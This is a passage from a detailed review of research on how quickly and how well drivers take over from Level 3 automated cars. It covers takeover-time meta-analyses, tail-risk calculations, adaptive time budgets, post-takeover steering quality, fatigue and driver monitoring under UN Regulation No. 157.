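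The table shows how many seconds each factor adds to the average takeover time, according to comparisons within experiments and the model. The model starts at 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task without holding anything and hears an urgent takeover request.

| Factor | Within the same experiment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hands | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
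| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Sound in the request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

The methods show these effects going in the same direction but sometimes give different sizes. The estimated effect of a handheld device is more than twice as large in one column as in the other. The first-column figures for sound and vibration compare these signals with a purely visual one, and each comes from at most five studies.

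The model's effects multiply, so we can combine them to estimate the takeover time of the driver with the paperback. Low urgency multiplies the time by 1.59 and holding something multiplies it by 1.26, which gives an average of about 4.3 seconds for drivers like her. This is within the range that the newspaper experiment suggests.

Drivers take over more slowly when they are holding a device, mainly because they have to move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing posture took longer than noticing and understanding the signal. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent and mounting the screen in the car instead. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks that occupied the eyes and the mind lengthened takeovers, and that tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened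 them more.

Practice made drivers about a second faster by their second takeover, a large effect given that the average takeover time was 2.7 seconds. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A car owner who has heard no unplanned request for months may be slower than the drivers in these studies. Drivers who could anticipate the request, for instance from the weather or traffic, were about half a second faster.

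A visual signal alone works poorly when the driver is looking elsewhere. Adding a second type of signal, as the Regulation requires, helps, but a third seems to add little. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds with a visual signal alone, 1.97 with sound added and 1.95 with sound and vibration. Zhang and colleagues found that signals indicating the hazard's location did not make drivers any faster, although they might help drivers choose what to do.

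The evidence on age is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in another task. But in a study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds, while younger ones took 3.61. Neither result covers the oldest drivers, since few experiments have included anyone over eighty.

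The effects of traffic and urgency are less certain than they appear in the table. A more recent review of 51 studies, covering Levels 2 and 3, found that takeover times were shorter in heavier traffic and longer after urgent requests. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on both points, but they too found that drivers take longer when they have more time.

### Why more time makes drivers slower

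Drivers differ in how quickly they can take over and how quickly they choose to, a distinction Zhang and colleagues borrow from research on braking in ordinary cars. A driver who sees a wreck five seconds ahead acts at once, while one with half a minute finishes reading a sentence, puts the book somewhere safe, adjusts the seat and looks in the mirrors before taking over.

The time drivers are given strongly affects how quickly they take over, as the most extreme averages show. In an experiment where people had to brake for a bright red stop sign, they took 0.87 seconds. In another, where the car gave a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. The countdown in effect told them there was no hurry, so their slower average doesn't show that they were less capable.

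In experiments where the car can crash, the time until the crash also limits the takeover times that can be recorded. If the car hits the obstacle after five seconds, a driver who would have needed eight has no recorded takeover time. Zhang and colleagues point out that some studies had drivers who never reacted, and that reported averages are too low because they leave these people out. Shorter time budgets exclude more slow drivers in this way, so takeover times may increase with the budget partly because more slow drivers are included in the data.

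The rise in takeover time with longer time budgets also levels off when there is still an obstacle ahead. In a study that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers took over in 2.07 seconds when given three seconds, 2.98 when given seven, 3.47 when given eleven and 3.08 when given fifteen. Past a certain point, they used the extra time to prepare their manoeuvre or did not need it.

A carmaker could shorten the average takeover time by warning drivers later, but this would make the car more dangerous. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that Sanghavi and colleagues found drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, but their takeovers were safest and least demanding with seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design target, and that engineers should give drivers more time by improving sensors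 or letting vehicles exchange information.

### The slowest drivers

The distribution of takeover times is lopsided because nobody can respond instantly, but a few people take many times longer than the rest. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 average takeover times better than a bell curve did. Assuming that it also fits the times of individual drivers is reasonable for a rough calculation.

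Let *m* be the average takeover time and *s* its standard deviation. The curve then has the parameters

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2,

and the share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is

1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

If drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, then μ is 0.99 and σ is 0.47. Ten seconds is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, so 0.3 per cent of drivers would take longer than that. The table compares these invented figures with those for a slower invented group and for the two groups of readers in the study by Li and colleagues.

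| Drivers | Average | Standard deviation | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, fast | 3 s | 1.5 s | 2% | 0.3% |
| Invented, slow | 6 s | 4 s | 29% | 13% |
| Younger readers | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 5% | 0.8% |
| Older readers | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 8% | 1.2% |

If the average takeover time doubles from three seconds to six and the spread widens, late drivers become almost fifty times as common. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the spread, so whatever slows the typical driver will probably delay the slowest drivers even more.

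If a driver needs more than ten seconds to take over, the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre first, but that does not mean it will crash. The hypothetical fleet used earlier, with 20 million takeover requests a year, would begin about 54,000 of these manoeuvres a year if 0.3 per cent of takeovers were late, and about 2.5 million if 13 per cent were.

The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. On a bell curve with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, fewer than two drivers in a million would take longer than ten seconds, compared with nearly three in a thousand on the lognormal curve. A typical experiment has too few drivers to show which curve is right. If all 28 drivers in a study take over within ten seconds, the true share of late drivers could still be as high as 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the share is below 0.3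 per cent, about a thousand drivers would all have to take over in time.

The calculation also covers only drivers who respond. Researchers have to count a sleeping driver separately, not as a slow responder. If one driver in a hundred didn't respond, that would add one percentage point to the failure rate, more than three times the entire tail of the fast group.

The proportion of slow takeovers measured under one time limit also does not apply under another. Takeover times among drivers given a 60-second countdown had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, and according to the formula, 90 per cent of these drivers took more than ten seconds. Most would surely have been quicker if the car had given them only ten, so researchers have to test drivers with a ten-second limit to learn how many miss it.

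### A crash at the end of the budget

Many of these experiments test drivers on a task that UN Regulation No. 157 assigns to the car. In the BMW simulator, participants themselves had to brake or swerve to avoid the wreck.

In that scenario, a car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres in five seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², the limit before the Regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre, it needs 111 metres to stop. To stop in time without changing lanes, it would have to start braking within 1.7 seconds of the takeover request, but the average participant made the first input after 2.1 seconds. With seven seconds, the car could wait 3.7 seconds before braking. The average driver would have acted by then, but some of the slower ones would not.

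A driver in an approved car would therefore often take over while it was already slowing down. The deceleration might alert her faster than any warning tone, or it might reassure her that the car was handling the situation. She might also make things worse by grabbing the wheel while the car was stopping safely. Experiments in which the simulated car keeps driving towards the wreck without slowing down cannot show which of these happens.

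Recent experiments still use short time budgets. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* describes a Level 3 experiment that gave drivers five seconds before the critical event, partly out of concern that a longer warning might make them rely too much on the system. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* notes considerable debate over the right figure and uses seven seconds. Short budgets suit laboratory studies of attention because they quickly reveal differences between drivers, but they are less suitable for judging approved cars.

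In one of the two simulator studies in *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) programmed the car to stop by itself if the participant didn't take over, for example 30 metres before a construction site. This resembles the car's own fallback, but the study compared displays and did not compare drivers with the automatic stop.

The takeover-time studies are still useful for working out what makes drivers slower in approved cars. Zhang and colleagues argue that simulators can get the direction of an effect right even when the times in seconds are wrong. For example, a driver holding a phone will probably be slower than an empty-handed one in a real Mercedes-Benz too. The times themselves are less transferable, because nearly all of the 129 studies took place in simulators and only five used a real car. Drivers who know they can't be hurt may respond more slowly than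 they would on a motorway. But practice and expectation make participants faster, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in the cars of four manufacturers, with average takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. This suggests that real takeovers can be fast, but it is weak evidence about conditional automation unless the drivers were free to look away from the road, for example to read a book. Zhang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from their data about the likelihood of crashes or how long a safe time budget should be.

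### Budgets that adapt to the driver

If drivers and situations differ so much, a single time budget will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a "takeover buffer", the time she has left to act after her first input:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

Subtracting the average takeover time from the budget that researchers recommended in earlier experiments gives an estimated buffer of 6.0 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This estimate may well be too low, because researchers are unlikely to recommend a budget longer than the ones they tested. An experiment that finds seven seconds better than four, for example, does not show whether ten would be better still. In eight of the eleven studies that the review tabulates, the recommended budget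 was at least as long as the longest one tested.

The review also suggests that a time budget can be too long. Outcomes improve as the budget grows, level off and may eventually decline, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm. The decline is a hypothesis, shown as a curve that isn't fitted to data, and the outcomes include drivers' comfort and the efficiency of the handover as well as safety. One study in the review found that elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, another found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. The best budget for understanding the traffic may therefore be much longer than the best one for avoiding a crash.

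In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for the right buffer in a simulator experiment with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h, in three traffic densities and while doing a memory task at three levels of difficulty. They always had seven seconds before reaching a crash site. Nobody crashed, and after each takeover drivers used a slider to indicate how much more or less time they would have liked.

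Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds to take over, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted more time than the others. For a typical takeover time of *T* seconds, drivers wanted about 0.86*T* + 6.14 seconds, or 8.7 seconds for a driver who takes three. Takeovers went best when five or six seconds were left after the driver's first input, judging by both the drivers' ratings and how close they came to the crash site.

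This result does not establish that giving drivers a buffer of five or six seconds produces a good takeover. The budget was always seven seconds, so only drivers who responded within two seconds could have that much time left. Those drivers may have been more skilled or faced an easier situation. Designing an adaptive system requires knowing whether a driver who needs five seconds to respond would do equally well with an eleven-second budget, but the experiment did not vary the budget.

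When researchers compare different time budgets, fast responses go with short warnings and worse driving. When every driver has the same seven seconds, a fast response leaves more time for the manoeuvre and goes with better driving, so the two findings are consistent.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint derived a simple rule from the drivers' preferences. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Its average error against those preferences was 13 per cent smaller than that of the fixed seven-second budget. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine would probably have done better too. The rule also oddly shortens the budget once the predicted takeover time passes three seconds. A driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one predicted to need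 3.1 gets only 8.40.

No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget. Gomaa and colleagues also propose adaptive strategies that their participants did not experience. In studies with 37 and 29 participants, they tested budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds and different positions for the visual warning. They suggest longer budgets for harmless handovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings. Their proposal and the one from the first experiment could be tested in a trial where the car actually adjusts its warning, but neither has yet been shown to make takeovers safer.

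UN Regulation No. 157 would also limit such a system, because the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects an unplanned event. It may not delay the request for a quick driver and cannot make it earlier for a slow one, although it can slow down to give the slow driver more time. Adapting the timing would work better for planned events, since the car could request a takeover earlier from a driver with a laptop on her knees than from one looking out of the window.

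## How well people drive after taking over

A driver who takes over quickly may still drive worse afterwards. In *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) had 79 people resume driving in a simulator in four non-critical situations. Some had been writing an email, reading a news text or watching a video, while a control group had nothing to do. The occupied drivers put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group and were little slower, if at all, to intervene. But those who had been reading or watching a video then drove 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane on average.

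Zeeb and colleagues suggest that drivers get physically ready to drive almost by reflex, while distraction impairs their understanding of the situation. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) filmed 17 Volvo employees in a real car on a test track, who were playing a game on a tablet when the takeover request came. Most had their hands on the wheel within two seconds, at about the time they began to look at the traffic. Most looked at the instrument display before they looked at the road (11 of the 17 after a short automated drive, and 14 after a longer one).

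### What the measures miss

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality, and each of the usual measures misses part of it. Cao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* that the lack of a standard set of measures makes it hard to combine findings. Shi and Bengler (2022) write in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* that many experiments report reaction times but no systematic measure of quality.

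| Measure | What researchers calculate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | Average distance from the lane centre | Whether the car drifted towards a lorry or an empty lane |
| Variation in lane position | Standard deviation of the car's sideways position | A steady course too close to the edge; a correct lane change looks like bad driving |
| Steering variability | Spread of the steering angle, or the frequency of small corrections | Whether the corrections were skilful or nervous |
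| Peak acceleration | Hardest braking, speeding up or cornering | Whether the situation called for it |
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of the gap divided by the closing speed | Danger from behind or from the side |
| Mirror checks | Number and length of glances | Whether the driver took in what was there |
| Crashes | Number of collisions | Near misses, and any risk too small to show up in a few dozen drivers |

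A car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. If the driver then brakes as hard as she can, she may score well on minimum time to collision but badly on peak acceleration. Whether her braking was dangerous depends on the traffic behind her, which neither measure includes.

### Compared with manual driving

To show that automation makes people drive worse, an experiment needs to compare driving after a takeover with manual driving in the same situation. Few experiments do this, according to *It's about time!* by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022). The paper reports that in the BMW simulator study by Gold and colleagues, where a crash blocked the lane, drivers who had just taken over reached accelerations two to three times as high as manual drivers did, and some strayed out of their lane. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover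 Issues* describes a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but then braked less effectively than in manual driving. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness.

Late reactions explain some of the harsher driving. In the five-second version of the BMW experiment, drivers who had to take over reacted almost a second later than manual drivers. At 120 km/h, a driver who starts that much later must brake about 30 per cent harder to stop before the wreck, or swerve about two-thirds harder to get round it. Those differences are probably too small to explain all of a two- or threefold increase.

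On the test track, the request came before the hazard was visible, and most of the difference disappeared. Participants followed another car at 60 to 70 km/h while a second driver in the back seat simulated the automation. The request sounded 9 to 11 seconds before a narrow passage between traffic cones, and the car in front hid the cones for five to seven seconds after the request. Each participant drove through the cones during manual driving and after automated drives of 4.5 and 14 minutes.

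| Average in the cone passage | Manual | After 4.5 min of automation | After 14 min of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the first cone when steering began | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Highest speed | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Peak acceleration along the road | 0.85 m/s² | 1.04 m/s² | 1.17 m/s² |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |

Nobody crashed, and drivers began steering no later after automation than in manual driving. Their sideways acceleration was up to 23 per cent higher, but still far from that of an emergency swerve. They were also driving faster, which explains about half of the increase, since sideways acceleration on a given path rises with the square of speed. Pipkorn and colleagues think the car may have slowed while drivers searched for the accelerator, and that drivers then sped up to catch the car in front, which they had been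 told to follow closely.

This is the best evidence here that a well-timed handover can lead to nearly normal driving, but the study's design favours the automated drives. Participants practised in the cones and then always did the manual run first, so they had driven the passage at least twice before they took over from the automation. Practice may therefore have hidden some of the harm, and an owner who meets unfamiliar roadworks would not have had that practice.

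### How long control takes to settle

The most quoted figure for the recovery period, 35 to 40 seconds, comes from *Transition to manual* by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014). They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove 88 kilometres of motorway several times at about 110 km/h. In one drive, the automation ran for six minutes at a time, then switched off and left the driver in control for a minute. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

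The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into five-second blocks. Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds. Over the next 10 to 15 seconds they made far more than they would later, and the car wandered in its lane. Steering and lane position settled after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had covered more than a kilometre.

Merat and colleagues found that the car's position in the lane varied least in the first ten seconds after takeover. By that measure alone, those seconds would be the best driving of the minute, but the researchers conclude that drivers had not yet properly resumed control. Steering corrections are just as ambiguous. Frequent small corrections are usually associated with a demanding drive, but here the researchers judged that drivers who made more of them were in better control.

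The evidence for the 35 to 40 seconds is weaker than the figure's popularity suggests. None of the drives was manual throughout, so the experiment shows when people's driving stopped changing, but not whether it had returned to normal or how unsteady it would have been without automation. The published statistics imply that the analysis of lane position over time included only 20 drivers. The time was also measured from when the automation switched itself off. A car approved under UN Regulation No. 157 keeps driving until somebody takes over or it begins to stop, so part of the first 10 to 15 seconds of delay would come before the handover. That leaves 20 to 30 seconds of unsettled driving.

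Other experiments found that drivers steadied sooner. Appendix data in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* show no significant change in steering variability between the time windows that began eight, ten and twelve seconds in. Drivers' skin conductance, which reflects arousal, took longer to settle than their steering and was still changing between the last two windows. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues cite a study on public roads in which all drivers had steadied within five seconds, but those drivers faced no hazard after taking over.

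These times measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. An uneventful takeover on a real road may take only a few seconds to settle, while the Leeds result is a reason to check at least the first 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might count as a "comfortable transition time", but their drivers spent most of that time driving, so the figure doesn't mean a car should give 40 seconds' warning. If part of the recovery is getting used to the steering again, a driver who waits longer before taking the wheel will still need to do that afterwards.

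### Compared only with other takeovers

Most of the evidence compares groups of drivers who all take over from automation, so it can show which takeovers go worse, but not how much worse they are than ordinary driving. Zeeb and colleagues' experiment has the same limit, because its control group also took over from automation. In a lane 3.75 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has about 90 centimetres to spare on each side, so a shift of 8 to 9 centimetres uses up roughly a tenth of that margin. This is a small effect for the average driver, though a few drivers may have drifted much further.

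*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments. Non-driving tasks worsened takeovers, particularly when they made the same demands on the driver as driving. Reading, for example, also requires the eyes. Evidence that shorter time budgets impaired performance was weak. The review's definition of performance includes both the timing and the quality of the response, so the overall finding on non-driving tasks does not by itself establish that distracted people steer or brake worse.

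Researchers have recently tried to work out what makes some takeovers rougher than others. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared situation awareness with spare capacity, which is what remains of a driver's ability after subtracting the demands of the task:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand.

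Researchers analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, in the same set-up as the experiment on adaptive time budgets. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the drivers looked, and after each takeover the drivers rated their awareness, their ability and the difficulty of the task. A machine-learning model first predicted how each person had driven, based only on characteristics such as age and experience. The researchers then added awareness or spare capacity to the model to see how much its average error fell.

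| Prediction | Error reduction from awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 10% | 3%, not significant |
| Largest steering angle | 4%, not significant | 18% |
| Peak acceleration | 2%, not significant | 18% |
| Hardest braking | 3%, not significant | 16% |
| Minimum time to collision | None | 2%, not significant |

Drivers with little spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Awareness mainly helped to predict how fast people reacted. These results are uncertain evidence against the theory that lost awareness makes handovers dangerous, because drivers filled in the ratings after taking over. Someone who has just braked violently is likely to call the task difficult, so the harsh braking may have caused a low rating of spare capacity. The eye-tracking data have a similar weakness, since the recordings ran until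 the driver had finished changing lanes.

A car couldn't rely on such a model either. Even with spare capacity included, the model's predictions of the hardest braking were off by an average of 2.5 m/s², about the difference between gentle and firm braking. Neither factor significantly improved the prediction of minimum time to collision, the measure closest to an actual crash.

The same data show that mirror checks are a poor measure of how well someone takes over. Drivers who looked at the side mirrors more often and for longer tended to steer more sharply, perhaps because they were struggling to find a gap. Confident drivers who barely checked their mirrors were among the most satisfied with their own performance. A carmaker that asks customers to rate a handover may therefore get some of its highest ratings from drivers who barely checked their mirrors.

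### When an unsteady takeover becomes dangerous

On an empty, straight motorway, a driver can drift a few centimetres and brake slightly too hard without endangering anyone. Merat and colleagues report that in their earlier simulator work, other tasks did little harm when the driving was straightforward, but performance deteriorated when drivers had to resume control and change lanes because of an incident ahead.

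Liang and colleagues note that a driver who takes over quickly by braking hard puts pressure on the vehicles behind. At 110 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking. If both cars then brake equally hard to a stop, she needs a gap of at least that length to avoid a collision. Many drivers follow more closely than that, but if a simulator records only the distance to the obstacle ahead, the manoeuvre counts as a success.

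Taking over at roadworks in busy traffic is harder still. The driver has to find a gap, judge the speed of cars coming up behind and steer accurately with little room to spare, all when her steering is least steady. Taking over for a motorway exit after a long warning is far easier, even if the lane-keeping figures are identical.

### What helps

Requesting a takeover before the hazard appears has the most direct experimental support. In the second Volvo experiment, 48 people drove for half an hour before the car in front swerved aside, three seconds before it would have hit a stationary balloon car. One group got the takeover request 18 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and another got it 9 seconds before. A third group had steered throughout with adaptive cruise control on, so the comparison was not with fully manual driving. Everyone avoided the balloon car. The early-request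 group braked first, some of them before the car in front had moved aside. The cruise-control group braked next, and the late-request group braked last.

The balloon car had been briefly visible on a bend when it was about 11 seconds away, and drivers with the early request could already have been watching the road by then. The cruise-control group had the same view but braked later, so the request itself probably made people more cautious. None of the 33 people who received a request crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on the same scenario, in which about a third of drivers crashed after supervising a near-perfect Level 2 system that gave no warning. However, zero crashes among 33 people is statistically compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 9 per cent.

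Weaver and DeLucia found that the displays tested so far for giving drivers more information about the situation did not affect takeover performance, though they recommend further work on them. A driver who has just looked up has to read the display as well as the road, and the Volvo recordings suggest that many people read the display first.

Predictable handovers may also help. In Leeds, drivers' gaze was steadier when the automation switched off every six minutes than when it switched off because they had looked away. But in the second case, drivers were distracted by definition, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of predictability from that of already watching the road. The difference in lane-keeping between the two drives was not statistically significant.

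In a staged handover, drivers get ready before they have to deal with the hazard. The first Volvo experiment was staged in this sense, because drivers held down two buttons to switch the automation off and only then had to steer through the cones. After the longer automated drive, 4 of the 17 drivers released the buttons too soon and had to try again, but nobody did after the shorter one. A second try matters little with six seconds left, but close to an obstacle it could use up the time the stage was meant to provide. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest letting drivers take over by steering or braking instead, which also means they don't have to look down for a button.

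Steering support that fades out gradually is promising because it would still be working while the driver gets used to the wheel. UN Regulation No. 157 allows it. The Leeds measurements suggest that the length of the fade matters, since steering was most erratic 10 to 25 seconds after the automation switched off, and support that disappeared after three seconds would miss that period. None of the experiments described here tested such a fade, so its benefit is still a hypothesis. It also would not help a driver who steers smoothly into an occupied lane.

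### A completed handover

The Regulation makes some ways of taking over depend on whether the driver seems attentive, but only at the moment the system releases control. It doesn't limit how far the driver may then drift, how hard they may brake or how close they may come to another car. The car meets every requirement for a transfer of control even if the driver glances at the road, takes the wheel and drifts for the next half-minute.

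A log of completed handovers is therefore evidence that drivers were available and responded, but it can't establish that they drove safely afterwards. To find that out, a carmaker would have to record steering, braking and distances to other vehicles for perhaps 40 seconds after each takeover, and compare them with the same driver's ordinary driving on similar roads. Even then, the carmaker would not know whether the car would have done better by stopping itself, which was not tested in any of the experiments here.

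## What long standby does to drivers, and whether the car can tell

The longest automated drive in the Volvo tests lasted half an hour, and in many simulator studies drivers have to take over after a few minutes. An owner may spend an hour a day on standby for years, long enough to get sleepy, stop glancing at the road and perhaps get out of practice. The car has to check that the driver could still respond, so much depends on how well its sensors can detect whether that is true.

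### An hour with nothing to do

Drivers can tire in an automated car because they have too little to do, which psychologists call passive fatigue. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) reviewed the evidence in *General Safety Regulation*, a study by the British research company TRL for the European Commission, and found several experiments in which people were drowsier during automated driving than manual driving. They also warned that passive fatigue may impair drivers' judgement of their own state, and a driver who doesn't notice she is too tired to drive won't stop for a rest. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports similar findings from a test track, where researchers recorded drivers' brain activity.

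In a simulator experiment for the German transport ministry, participants sat through 60 minutes of conditionally automated driving and then had to take over. The researchers encouraged fatigue in one condition and let people stay alert with activities of their choice in the other. In the fatigue condition, a quarter of the participants temporarily showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes.

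People in the fatigue condition handled the takeover no worse than those in the alert condition. This is reassuring about boredom but much less so about sleep, because most of the fatigue occurred well before the takeover, and some of those who had nodded off may have been awake again for a while. Three-quarters of the group never became very tired, so the result mostly describes people who were reasonably awake.

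Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether fatigue affects takeovers. One study of long automated drives found that a monotonous task might make people worse at taking over. In two of a series of four experiments, researchers detected changes in drivers' state after long drives or different tasks, but found no effect of those changes on the takeover. The traffic situation had a strong influence. Moderate drowsiness may therefore have an effect that is too small to detect reliably when takeovers vary so much in difficulty.

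Huysamen and colleagues and the German government both think that a non-driving task can hold off passive fatigue. A driver reading a paperback is therefore less likely to fall asleep than one staring at the motorway, but she will take longer to put her hands on the wheel.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found signs that waiting with nothing to do is a strain. Their 38 participants rode in a simulated automated car while they held a conversation, did a memory task or simply waited. People with no task showed about five brief electrical skin responses, which accompany arousal, compared with two during the memory task, and they rated the drive as more mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that watching for a rare emergency keeps people tense without occupying them. However, the number of skin responses per minute did not differ significantly, so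 part of the gap may reflect how long each stretch of driving lasted.

### Waking up to a takeover request

People who have just woken react slowly and make poor decisions for a while, an effect known as sleep inertia. It is usually worst in the first few minutes. A driver woken by the takeover signal may have only ten seconds before the car begins to stop, and if she takes the wheel in that time, she does so when she is least fit to drive.

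A driver who sleeps through the signal to take over may be safer than one who half wakes, because the car comes to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. A half-awake driver can take control by steering, or by braking with a hand on the wheel, before she understands what is on the road.

Average takeover times are of little use for estimating how long a sleeping driver needs, because nearly all the participants in the research were awake. To find out, researchers have to let people fall asleep in an automated car, wake them with a takeover request, and measure both their response time and their driving. The experiment for the German transport ministry came close, since some participants did fall asleep, but the takeover request was set for a fixed time rather than for when they were sleeping.

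### Trust and the glance at the road

According to Huysamen and colleagues, drivers trust an automated system more and look at the road less as they gain experience with it. Some also move the seat back to make room for a laptop, or swap their driving glasses for reading glasses. When the takeover request sounds, a driver who has done either has more to undo than one who only has to put down a book. Huysamen and colleagues worry that a driver short of time would leave the seat where it was and sit on its edge to reach the pedals.

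United Nations Regulation No. 157 requires the car to detect whether the driver is in "an appropriate driving position" but doesn't define one. Huysamen and colleagues wanted a firmer rule that would stop a Level 3 driver from moving the seat significantly while the system was driving. They also wanted to bar drivers from taking over without the glasses they need for driving, but did not know whether sensors could check this reliably.

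This behaviour is not necessarily misuse, since conditional automation exists so that people can stop watching the road. But drivers who still look up now and then know roughly how busy the motorway is, and they lose that knowledge as they trust the car more and look up less. Researchers have measured this decline in glances, but it is less clear whether trusting drivers also take over worse, because they may also trust the car's alarm and respond to it sooner than sceptical drivers would.

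### Handovers that come weeks apart

Researchers know much less about rare takeovers than about frequent ones. Azimi and colleagues staged six takeovers per participant, and Liang and colleagues staged nine. Even an experiment with a single takeover at the end of an hour does a poor job of reproducing everyday use, because someone who has come to a laboratory to sit in an automated car probably expects something to happen.

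Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This figure measures how much people gain from a first attempt, not how quickly they lose that gain, so it can't be used to predict how much slower an owner will be after two months without a request. Drivers might keep most of the gain for years, as they do with riding a bicycle, or they might forget within days what the signal sounds like.

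The long gaps between requests make the question impractical to study in a laboratory. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner travels 10,000 kilometres a year with the system on and gets an unplanned request every 2,000 kilometres. That is five requests a year, or about one every ten weeks. Showing that fewer than 0.3 per cent of drivers are late takes about a thousand takeovers, all of them on time. It would take 200 such owners a year to produce that many, but a carmaker with 2,400 of these cars on the road could collect them in a month.

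Some researchers have started to observe people for longer, but for a different purpose. Many of the participants in the study by Azimi and colleagues wore a wrist sensor for seven days before the simulator session and answered daily questions about their sleep and stress. These data can show how rested people were when they arrived, but not how months of automated driving had affected them.

Loss of driving skill is harder still to establish. Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, a motorist still drives by hand on other roads and is unlikely to forget how to steer. But she could get out of practice at the things the system does for her, such as judging a gap in fast motorway traffic, and an unplanned takeover is likely to require those skills. People who buy such a car soon after passing their test may never get that practice.

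The unsteady steering that researchers recorded in the first half-minute after a takeover is not evidence of lost skill. Drivers on the Volvo test track had steered through the same cones by hand earlier in the session, so they knew how. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test owners' manual driving before they got the car and again after a year or two, and compare the results with those of similar drivers without such a system. Until someone does, the claim that Level 3 owners become worse drivers is an extrapolation.

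### How a car observes its driver

The car uses a pressure sensor in the seat and a switch in the belt buckle to detect whether somebody is sitting there with the belt fastened. Both are simple and reliable, but neither can distinguish a driver who is reading from one who has fainted.

For years, carmakers have detected drowsiness from the way people steer. According to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, the software looks for steering movements typical of fatigue and brief lapses into sleep, and often also considers the time of day and the length of the journey. This method fails at Level 3 because the car does the steering.

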